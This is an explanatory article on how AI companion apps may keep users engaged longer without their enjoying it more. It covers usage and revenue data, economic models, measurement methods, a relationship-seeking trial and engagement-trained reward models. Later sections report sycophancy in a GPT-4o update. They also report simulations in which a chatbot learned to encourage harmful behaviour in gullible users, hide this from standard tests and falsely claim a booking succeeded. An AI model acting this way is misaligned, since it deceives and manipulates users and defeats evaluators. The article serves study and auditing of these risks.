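# Engagement-maximising design in AI companions: how to tell when users stay longer without enjoying it more

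## What AI companions are and why their makers count time

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company offers mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Users type or speak to it, usually in a phone app, and a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) produces replies in the voice of a character with a name and a personality. Replika gives each user one character, while Character.AI, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Chai let users choose among many. Engagement-maximising design means choosing features, replies or training targets because they increase use. Many of these companies have a reason to do this because they earn more when people use the product more. It is hard to tell whether a product holds people longer than they would choose, because the company's logs show the same minutes whether people stay out of enjoyment, habit, politeness or curiosity.

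### Companions and general assistants

Researchers usually define an AI companion by its relationship with the user. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, adopt a definition that covers any robot or conversational agent with enough intelligence, autonomy and social skill to "establish and maintain long-term relationships with users". De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, instead distinguish companions by their marketing. Companion apps advertise a continuing emotional relationship, while voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa handle practical requests and ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool.

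An auditor can easily apply the marketing test by reading the app store page, but the test misses everyone who confides in ChatGPT. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, a report on a Stanford workshop that the AI company Anthropic co-organised, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category" and argues that the same risks can arise in any sufficiently capable chatbot. Survey data support the point about use. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), surveyed Americans who turn to chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes and found that 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI.

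Looking at what a company sells suits a study of its aims, but a study of what happens to users also has to include people who use an assistant as a companion.

### How many people use them, and for how long

Estimates of how many American adults use AI companions range from a few per cent to more than a third, and much of the variation comes from how the question is worded. In May 2026, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center put the figure at 27% of adult internet users. It counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves, which two-thirds of the group had done. Only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of all adult internet users.

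The polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults in the same month whether they had ever used "AI companion apps". 35% said yes, though 10% had done so just once and only 8% called themselves frequent users (*Few Americans have used AI companion apps*, 2026). The 35% looks high because only about half of American adults use AI chatbots of any kind, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). It would mean that roughly seven in ten chatbot users had tried a companion app. Some respondents were probably thinking of general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

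Figures for young people vary just as much. DatingNews reports that 12% of the 18- to 24-year-olds surveyed by the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower had used a companion app in the previous three months, and only a third of those users said they wanted companionship. A survey of teenagers by the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that nearly three-quarters had used such platforms and half used them regularly. According to Digital Journal, 30% gave entertainment as a reason and 28% gave curiosity about the technology.

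Companion apps stand out for how much time people spend on them. Americans spent about 580 million hours on them in the first quarter of 2025, according to Sensor Tower estimates cited by DatingNews, and the 2026 figure is 705 million. Before Character.AI went bankrupt, its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it had 20 million monthly users, who averaged 80 minutes a day. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares this with 95 minutes for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. General assistants average much less. Anthropic's Claude had the highest average among them in January 2026, at 34.7 minutes per daily user, according to data from the analytics firm Apptopia reported by Fortune (2026). Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) gives ChatGPT about 215 minutes per user per month, or about seven minutes a day.

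*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) estimates that companion platforms receive between 1.1 and 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide, but puts the average session at three and a half minutes.

The figures need not conflict, because they divide time by different things. Suppose someone opens a companion app on three days in a month, and on each of those days makes twenty short visits totalling 80 minutes. That person averages 80 minutes per day of use, 240 minutes per month, eight minutes per calendar day and four minutes per session. A company can publish any of these figures. An auditor should ask for the total time, the number of people it covers and the rule for counting someone as a user, because a high figure per daily user may only mean that casual users have left.

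### How companions earn money

Companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that all three benefit from longer use. Some benefit much more directly than others. The best public numbers come from a draft Hong Kong stock exchange listing document by MiniMax, the Chinese company that makes Talkie (called Xingye in China). In the first nine months of 2025, the app averaged 20 million monthly users and took in $18.75 million, of which $11.19 million came from advertising, $6.60 million from subscriptions and $0.96 million from in-app top-ups.

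Advertising comes closest to a payment for time. MiniMax records the revenue when a user views or clicks on an advertisement, so a longer visit gives it more chances to earn. The company says it expects advertising to keep contributing revenue as its user base and "engagement levels" expand. Advertising brings in only about six cents per monthly user per month, but it matters because most users pay nothing. About 1.39 million people made a payment during the nine months, equal to 7% of the average number of monthly users, and they spent about $5 each.

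Subscribers, by contrast, pay in advance, so another hour of chat within the month adds nothing to the company's income. The company needs them to renew, and someone who has stopped opening the app is unlikely to do so. Subscriptions therefore reward companies for encouraging habit and attachment more than long sessions, and for reserving some features for paying customers. Character.AI made most of its revenue from a $9.99 monthly plan with extras such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

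In-app purchases fall somewhere between the two. Users buy credits and exchange them for virtual items, and the longer they talk, the more chances they have to spend.

However, longer conversations also cost the maker money. A social network pays little to show one more post, but a companion's maker pays for computing every time the model replies. At MiniMax, this computing made up more than 90% of the cost of sales. Its consumer products, which also include a video generator, together earned less than five cents of gross profit per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 and made a gross loss in 2024. A company with costs like these loses money when users chat for free without seeing advertisements.

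People spent a lot of time on Character.AI, but the company made little money from them. According to PYMNTS, its revenue in 2025 was running at about $30 million a year, or roughly $1.50 for each of its 20 million monthly users. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Citing the court papers, Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company spent heavily on running the product, earned little from it and judged the business unsustainable even without its large legal bills. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the service was still running, that it hoped to sell the business under court supervision, and that it would wind the platform down if it received no workable bid.

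A company's revenue model is only a reason for suspicion. It helps an auditor guess whether the company wants people to spend more time with the companion, because it sells advertisements, or to keep renewing their subscriptions. Proving that the company designs for either goal requires other evidence, such as its internal targets or signs that it trained its model for longer conversations.

### Staying and enjoying

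Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in time, messages, words or return visits, so a user who sends forty angry messages is highly engaged. In ordinary speech an "engaging" film is a good one, and that meaning easily gets into company reports. Hwang and colleagues avoid it by listing engagement as "a behavior (vs. perception)".

Retention is the share of users who come back after a set number of days. If 1,000 people install an app on 1 March and 200 of them open it on 8 March, its seven-day retention is 20%. Retention can change independently of session length. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but lose many of their users in the long run. Dating apps retain new users better than companion apps do, according to Sensor Tower data reported in DatingNews.

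Enjoyment is how pleasant users say a chat is, or how pleasant they expect continuing it to be. Satisfaction is their later judgement that the time was well spent. Users can enjoy a chat without being satisfied afterwards, just as someone can love a late film and regret watching it the next morning.

If a television quiz stops for four minutes of advertisements just before the host reveals the answer, many viewers sit through advertisements they would otherwise have skipped. They stay longer without enjoying the programme more, but they don't necessarily dislike it, and they may rate the evening exactly as they would have without the break. Staying longer without enjoying something more is therefore a different finding from staying despite disliking it, and a company accused of the second can easily defend itself if the evidence shows only the first.

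Companion users can feel better after a chat and still think the bot wants to keep them talking. In the survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after interacting with AI, and 27% said their bot at times wants to keep them talking. However, the survey asked about mood afterwards, not enjoyment of the chat or satisfaction with the time spent, and most of these people were using ChatGPT.

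A dark pattern is a design that steers users towards the company's interest and against their own. A familiar example is a shopping site that labels the button for declining a discount "No, I like paying full price". Users may stay longer with a companion that understands them better and be glad to, so longer use alone does not make a feature a dark pattern.

### Four questions for a judge

Someone who has to judge a companion needs separate answers to four questions:

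1. Does the feature lengthen use, compared with the same product without it?
2. By what route does it do so: pleasure, curiosity, guilt, anger, habit, plain waiting?
3. Do users enjoy the extra time, or endorse it when they look back?
4. Does the extra time harm them?

Evidence on one of these questions rarely settles another. For example, De Freitas and colleagues found that users chatted for longer when a companion replied manipulatively to their goodbye, and attributed this to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. That helps explain why users stayed, but not whether staying harmed them.

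A feature can lengthen sessions without making them more enjoyable, as an invented example shows. A companion app adds a feature in which the character tells a story in five parts, releasing a new part every three minutes. The company gives the feature to a random half of its users, whose sessions last 26 minutes on average, against 20 for everyone else. It then gives a further group the whole story at once, and their sessions stay at 20 minutes, so the extra time comes from the wait between parts rather than the story itself. Users in every group rate the chat 5.2 out of 7 for enjoyment. The ratings alone cannot rule out that the extra six minutes were as pleasant as the rest, but when the company asks the next day, most users say they would rather have had the story all at once. After a month, the groups do not differ in sleep, loneliness or time spent with friends.

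The same company then improves the character's memory, so it recalls what users told it weeks ago. Sessions again rise from 20 to 26 minutes. This time enjoyment climbs to 5.9, and users say the next day that the time was well spent. After a month, however, the change has hurt the heaviest users, who sleep less than similar users without the improved memory and have dropped some of their evenings with friends. The company's chart of session length looks the same for this feature as for the serial story, although users neither enjoyed the story's extra minutes more nor endorsed them, and the company detected no harm from it.

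## Measuring enjoyment separately from time spent

Product teams usually treat longer sessions as a good sign, and there is a serious argument for doing so. Someone who spends half an hour with a companion gives up half an hour of sleep, television or company, so the chat was presumably worth more to them than any of those. Economists call this revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they choose. Time is also easier to collect data on, because a company records it automatically for every user, while only a small share of users will answer a survey, and some of those will say whatever sounds respectable.

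The argument fails when people choose things they don't want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be right. A company that watches only what users do can make the same mistake as the host and keep people longer than they want to stay, even if it sincerely wants to please them.

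### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the example into a mathematical model. A user consumes a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of whether to continue. If the last item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing what the impulsive self is likely to do once inside. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

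The model has four quantities:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.

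While the reflective self is interested, the user gains v − W per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing to the user, but the visit continues for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W. The expected length of a visit (T) and the expected benefit to the user (S) are therefore:

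T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user stays away, and S and T are both zero. The company can see T in its logs but cannot see S.

An invented example shows how users can spend more time in an app while benefiting less from it. Suppose someone opens a companion app to send just one message, but after each message there is a probability p that they send another on impulse. The expected length of the chat is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) messages. If a redesign raises p from 0.8 to 0.9, the average chat doubles from 5 messages to 10, although no message is any better. Say that the message the user wanted is worth 12 points to them and that each message takes up time worth 1 point. Their average benefit from the visit then falls from 7 points to 2. If p rises above about 0.92, the visit is no longer worth making, and a user who had been averaging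 almost 12 messages stops opening the app.

If a user never acts on impulse (p = 0) and the redesign instead raises q from 0.8 to 0.9, the average chat again doubles from 5 messages to 10, but the benefit also doubles, from 55 points to 110. The company would see the same increase in chat length in both cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest visits gives the user no net benefit. But moreishness is not always bad for users. A funnier character may be both harder to leave and better company, and in a version of the model where moreishness (p) and value (v) rise together, users benefit up to a point, after which further increases make them worse off. Visits can also get longer without any extra impulse to stay, if the product takes longer to deliver something less valuable, as when a companion spreads two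 messages' worth of advice over ten.

The model fits a video feed better than a conversation. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that each item is independent of the last and that people don't form habits, but each reply in a chat affects the next, and users come back to the same character for months. The model also counts items, not minutes. Anyone applying it to a companion should look at both, because a slower reply adds minutes without adding messages.

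User behaviour can partly distinguish p from q. If visits get longer while fewer people choose to open the app, the product has probably become more moreish. Companion apps fit that pattern, with long sessions and heavy loss of users, though people leave for many other reasons. Kleinberg and colleagues also propose watching what users do when the app suggests a break. Those who still want to continue will carry on, while many of those who were staying on impulse will leave. Anything more definite requires asking users.

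### Ratings, regret and intended time

The simplest way to measure enjoyment is to ask users to rate it. Asking in the middle of a chat records how they feel at the time, but it interrupts the conversation and gives them a natural moment to stop, which changes the session length that the auditor is trying to explain. Asking at the end avoids this, but it produces only one rating for the whole session, so 20 good minutes can hide 6 dull ones, and users who quit in irritation may never answer.

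De Freitas and colleagues measured enjoyment by asking people whether they had felt that continuing the conversation would be fun, pleasant and enjoyable. That is the right question for finding out why someone stayed, because the decision depends on what they expected. But it doesn't measure how much they had enjoyed the chat up to then, or whether the extra minutes were as enjoyable as they expected. A test of a feature that prolongs chats needs to measure all three.

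Companies can also compare ratings across sessions of different lengths. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater than p. With companions, this comparison could easily mislead, because people who are already upset may both chat longer and give lower ratings. Comparing randomly assigned versions of the product is safer.

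Asking users whether they regret the time they spent comes closer to measuring satisfaction, since they judge it after the pleasure has passed. But some people will say they regret a chat because they are embarrassed to have talked to a machine, and others won't regret an hour they didn't notice spending. A company also shouldn't simply minimise regret because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, users who avoid a product altogether have no regrets about using it.

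Another approach is to ask users beforehand how long they would like to stay and compare their answers with the logged time. In the model, the average gap is exactly p/(1 − p), the part of the visit that the reflective self didn't want. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a similar comparison for phones, from a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. More than half said they used their phones too much. About 40% would ideally have cut their use by more than a fifth, and about 42% wanted no change.

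The weakness of this method is that plans can be wrong. A person who means to chat for ten minutes and has a wonderful half hour has willingly stayed twenty minutes longer than planned, so the auditor should ask again afterwards. It also matters whether the auditor asks how long users would like to spend or how long they expect to spend. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), the original report of the experiment, concluded that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. Someone who wants to spend ten minutes and wrongly expects to manage it will give the same answer to both questions.

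### Putting a price on use

Economists often prefer to ask what someone would pay to keep a product, or what payment they would accept to give it up. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT for a month, offering each one a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user would have needed $124.50, but the median was about $11, so a minority who value the tools very highly pull up the average. The offers were hypothetical and the question covered general chatbots, which many people use for work, so the figures can't be applied to companions.

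Even when real money is involved, the price people ask for giving something up can reflect dependence as well as pleasure. A smoker might demand a large sum to go without cigarettes for a month and still wish they had never started. Prices can also change once people have been without the product. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Participants' well-being improved, and afterwards they used Facebook less and put a lower value on it.

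People also set their price for leaving a platform on the assumption that everyone else will stay. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found that college students wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram. Yet the same students would have paid an average of $24 to have all participating students at their university, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $6 for Instagram. Many used the platforms because they feared missing out. This shows that someone can demand money to leave a product they wish did not exist. The gap is probably smaller for AI companions, because a companion mostly talks to one person in private.

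Researchers can also pay people to use something less and watch what they do. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, one group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of six popular apps and browsers over three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. This alone shows little about self-control, because it shows only that an hour they gave up was worth less than $2.50 to them. But six weeks after the payments stopped, the group was still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of the earlier use was habit.

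To measure self-control, Allcott and colleagues gave people a tool for setting their own daily limits on social media. Although there was no reward for using the tool, 89% did, and average social media use fell by 22 minutes a day. People who were happy with their social media use would have had no reason to limit it. They used an economic model to estimate from these results that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use. They add that this doesn't mean social media harms its users overall, since people can use something more than they would like and still get a lot from it.

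The limit-setting test would suit companions well, and a company could run it cheaply by offering the tool to a random half of its users. But the test would miss users who don't know they have a problem. Allcott and colleagues also guided participants in setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and they think the effect would have been smaller without that guidance.

### Wanting and liking

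All of these instruments measure enjoyment at one moment or over one period. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something while liking it less over time, like a gambler who no longer has much fun at the machines but still can't keep away from them.

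In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, impulse only affects people who are already using the product, so the reflective self can avoid it by not opening the app. Wanting is broader because it can also lead someone to return deliberately the next day. A user may plan their evening around a companion whose conversation has become rather dull, and asking how long they intended to spend would show no gap between intended and actual time.

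### A month with a relationship-seeking AI

The best evidence on whether chatbot users stay longer without enjoying it more comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025). They recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 of the 1,996 who started the conversations reached the final session.

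Each participant talked to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the model acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity or subtracting it. Adding the pattern made the AI joke, express feelings, claim life experiences and show interest in a bond, while subtracting it made the AI cold and formal. The researchers chose this method over written instructions partly because users could not talk the AI out of its assigned behaviour. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy, and gave half of them an AI that remembered earlier chats.

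The table shows the average difference between the two relationship-seeking versions and the two relationship-avoiding ones. Participants answered every question on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | When | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was (from "boring" to "engaging") | After each chat | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | After each chat | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | After each chat | +0.2 (not significant) |
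| Sadness that the week's chats were over | Weekly | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | Weekly | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | Weekly | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | Weekly | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | End of study | +5.8 |

On these averages, people both liked the warmer AI more and became more attached to it. Over time, however, wanting and liking diverged. Participants rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week's chats rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones.

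Appeal ratings for the relationship-seeking AI fell modestly, by 0.17 points per session, or roughly 3 points over the month. The gap with the colder versions also narrowed because their ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access for good. It may partly reflect the ending rather than an attachment that had been growing all month, since people also feel sad when a holiday or an evening class ends.

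Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI rose or fell over time. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern. If the relationship-seeking group also discussed emotional topics while the relationship-avoiding group discussed politics, there would be one more for every 11 people. However, the grouping uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell slightly counts the same as someone who came to find the AI tedious.

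Kirk and colleagues caution that attachment growing while excitement fades is not necessarily a bad sign, because the same thing happens in healthy human relationships as the novelty wears off and the bond deepens. They think the AI case differs because people's sense of connection and of being understood, which should grow in a good relationship, fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Participants' health also did not measurably improve. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on four weeks of short, scheduled chats, and many human friendships would also look unpromising after a month of similar contact.

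Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to well-being. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being into an emotional health score and a social health score. After a month, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health. People felt slightly better, by 2.5 points, straight after talking to the relationship-seeking AI, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

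The topic of conversation mattered a little more. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check whether discussing emotions had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once. The people who discussed politics had better emotional health than this third group, while those who discussed emotions were no different from it. This suggests that discussing emotions failed to help more than it did direct harm, although Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

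For someone judging a companion, the trial's biggest gap is that it didn't measure time spent. The researchers set the length of the chats and paid people to turn up, so the results can't show that a relationship-seeking AI makes anyone stay longer. Most of the evidence for wanting is self-reported. In the one behavioural test, participants could finish immediately or spend extra time, unpaid, saying goodbye to the AI. Of these participants, 44% chose to say goodbye, but the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly on average.

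The trial is still a strong argument for measuring more than once. A company that tested the warmer character in a single session would have seen its full 11-point advantage without knowing that most of it would disappear. A single question at the end would have been no better, because 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study. High ratings don't rule out a problem either. Appeal and attachment both peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking version, and the most intense one put people off, so a company that tunes its character for good ratings could produce the most attachment without trying to.

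### Showing that enjoyment stayed the same

Showing that users stayed longer with an AI companion is easier than showing that they didn't enjoy it more. Researchers usually test for a difference in enjoyment and report that there was none if the result is not statistically significant. But a non-significant result only means that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may be just as compatible with a large one.

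Suppose an auditor tests a feature on 80 people, half with it and half without, and asks them to rate their enjoyment from 0 to 100. The group with the feature scores 1 point higher on average, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 25. The 90% confidence interval, which is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −8 to +10 points, so the feature could make the chat much worse or much better. With 1,000 people in each group and the same 1-point difference, the interval would run from about −1 to +3. Neither result is statistically significant, but the larger study gives good evidence that any effect on enjoyment is small.

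An equivalence test formalises this reasoning. Before collecting any data, the auditor chooses a margin, which is the smallest difference in enjoyment that would matter, such as 5 points. The data rule out a true difference larger than this margin if the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and +5. The larger study passes this test and the smaller one fails. A 90% interval is the usual choice because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range, and each allows a 5% chance of error.

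Where the interval must lie depends on the claim being made about a feature. To show that the feature did not make chats meaningfully more enjoyable, the top of the interval only has to be below +5. To show that enjoyment stayed about the same, both ends must be inside the margin. To show that users enjoyed the chat less, the whole interval must be below zero. The study of 80 people supports none of these claims, and a company could fairly point that out.

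The trial by Kirk and colleagues found a precise result near zero: the relationship-seeking AI scored 0.2 points higher for helpfulness, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +2.3 and a 90% interval from about −1.5 to +2.0. This result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points but fail one with a margin of 1, so the margin has to be set before the result is known. By contrast, De Freitas and colleagues report only that enjoyment did not significantly explain why people stayed after a manipulative goodbye, which alone does not rule out a small role for it.

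Choosing the margin takes judgement. In the first session of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm AI and a cold one differed by 11 points, so a margin of 10 would treat a difference almost that large as too small to matter. Passing a test with a narrower margin is more convincing, but the test needs more people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 and the two versions are equally enjoyable, a test with a 5-point margin needs about 430 users in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin to 2.5 points requires about four times as many.

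## Finding out what the product is optimised for

A company can make a companion harder to leave even if nobody writes a manipulative line. It records which replies users answer and which ones they leave after, trains a second model on those records to predict whether a reply will keep someone talking, and then favours the replies that score highest. If hinting at a secret keeps people typing, users will get more hints. An auditor who searches the company's code for something incriminating may find nothing, and will learn more from how the company defined success.

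Engineers call the second model a reward model. A company can use its scores to choose among several drafts of each reply, which leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. It can also use them to retrain the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, which is a form of reinforcement learning. To see whether the change worked, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a random group of users, keeps another group on the old one, and compares what the two groups do.

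### How Chai trained for longer conversations

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, built such a system. The company used GPT-J, an open model that is tiny by today's standards, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary conversations made it bland. The method doesn't depend on this model, which is long out of date.

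A reward model learns from examples that someone has marked as good or bad. Paying people to mark them is slow, so Irvine and colleagues took the marks from users' behaviour and tried three kinds of label:

- The continuation label marks a reply as engaging if the user kept talking after it, and as unengaging if it was among the last before the user left.
- The retry label marks a reply as bad if the user pressed the button that asks for a different one.
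- The star label uses ratings from one to four, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

Suppose a chat contains ten replies, and the company labels the first eight 1 for success and the last two 0 for failure, whatever the user's reason for leaving. The last two replies count as failures even if the user had a train to catch. A kind "good night" also counts as a failure, because goodbyes come at the end of conversations. A reward model trained on these labels would probably score a graceful goodbye low, though Irvine and colleagues don't report which kinds of reply their model scored highly.

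Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on up to 24 million labelled replies. In the live app, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. Increasing the number of drafts from four to sixteen lengthened conversations by another 14% but quadrupled the computation required. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. The researchers settled on four drafts.

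The researchers measured engagement by mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session. They excluded conversations of more than 100 messages because a few very long ones made the average unstable. This makes statistical sense, but it removes the sessions that should worry an auditor most. On one day in October 2022, 1.2% of conversations on the app ran past 500 messages.

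In their abstract, Irvine and colleagues report tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, with conversations up to 70% longer and retention up by more than 30%. The results in the body of the paper are more modest. The largest increase in length there is 54%, and part of it came from switching to a different chatbot. The best result for a reward model alone was 51%. Those tests typically ran for twelve hours and mixed new and existing users. The retention figure comes from a separate test that followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models with no reward model at all:

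| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies users asked to replace | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best version would have raised that to 13. Irvine and colleagues did not publish the starting figure. They give each retention result a margin of about 4.5 points either way, so chance could explain the gap between the last two rows. The paper also reads like a draft, with placeholders where some numbers should be.

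Even so, it is risky to treat engagement as one thing. In the table, the reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. A company that wanted users to return would have chosen a different target from one that wanted long sessions, and its product would probably have felt different to use.

Irvine and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people enjoyed the chats more, because users who find the replies captivating will talk for longer and return more often. They collected star ratings but don't report whether ratings rose when conversations got longer. The fall in requests for a different reply is a faint sign that users found less to complain about. Higher retention is also mildly encouraging because, in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, opening the app is a more considered choice than sending one more message, though people also return out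 of habit. The tests therefore don't show whether Chai's users enjoyed the longer chats more, and they give no reason to think that users disliked them.

### How training on approval produces flattery

A company worried about optimising for time spent could instead reward the replies that users say they like. OpenAI tried a version of this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It kept its existing rewards and added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the rollout.

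OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare public account of how a company decided to launch a model it shouldn't have. The standard tests looked good, and users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update based on the users' reactions. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

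The new reward was probably one of several causes. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and its early view was that together these changes weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. In its first explanation, quoted in the OpenAI community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

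Researchers can use a simulation to study approval by itself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate the users of a small open model that already had safety training. After each round, they trained the chatbot towards replies the simulated users liked and away from those they disliked. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as a therapist about a temptation such as drugs or theft, and approved when it encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error the user couldn't see, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

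Few real users would reward a therapy chatbot for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. These users' background information suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged their harmful ideas and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the trained model and the original.

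Mixing safety examples into the training data, even when they made up three-quarters of it, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, whereas a companion has months to learn what a particular user likes to hear. An auditor who looks only at averages can miss the problem completely. A test of a companion should include invented users who seem lonely, dependent or easily led, and compare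 the replies they get with those other users get to the same message.

### Approval and time are different targets

A user might ask a companion whether to text an ex-partner at midnight. Training on approval favours a flattering answer such as "Yes, you deserve an answer", which may get a thumbs-up but end the chat, because the user leaves to write the text. Training on time spent favours an answer that leaves something unsaid, such as "Before you do, there's something odd about his last message", which may get no thumbs-up but keep the user chatting for ten more minutes.

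Chai's tests suggest that optimising for ratings can give different results from optimising for continued conversation. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so it may have had no effect. One that predicted ratings of at least three stars, and so mainly avoided the worst replies, lengthened them by about 10%. Irvine and colleagues got much larger increases when they trained directly on whether users continued the conversation.

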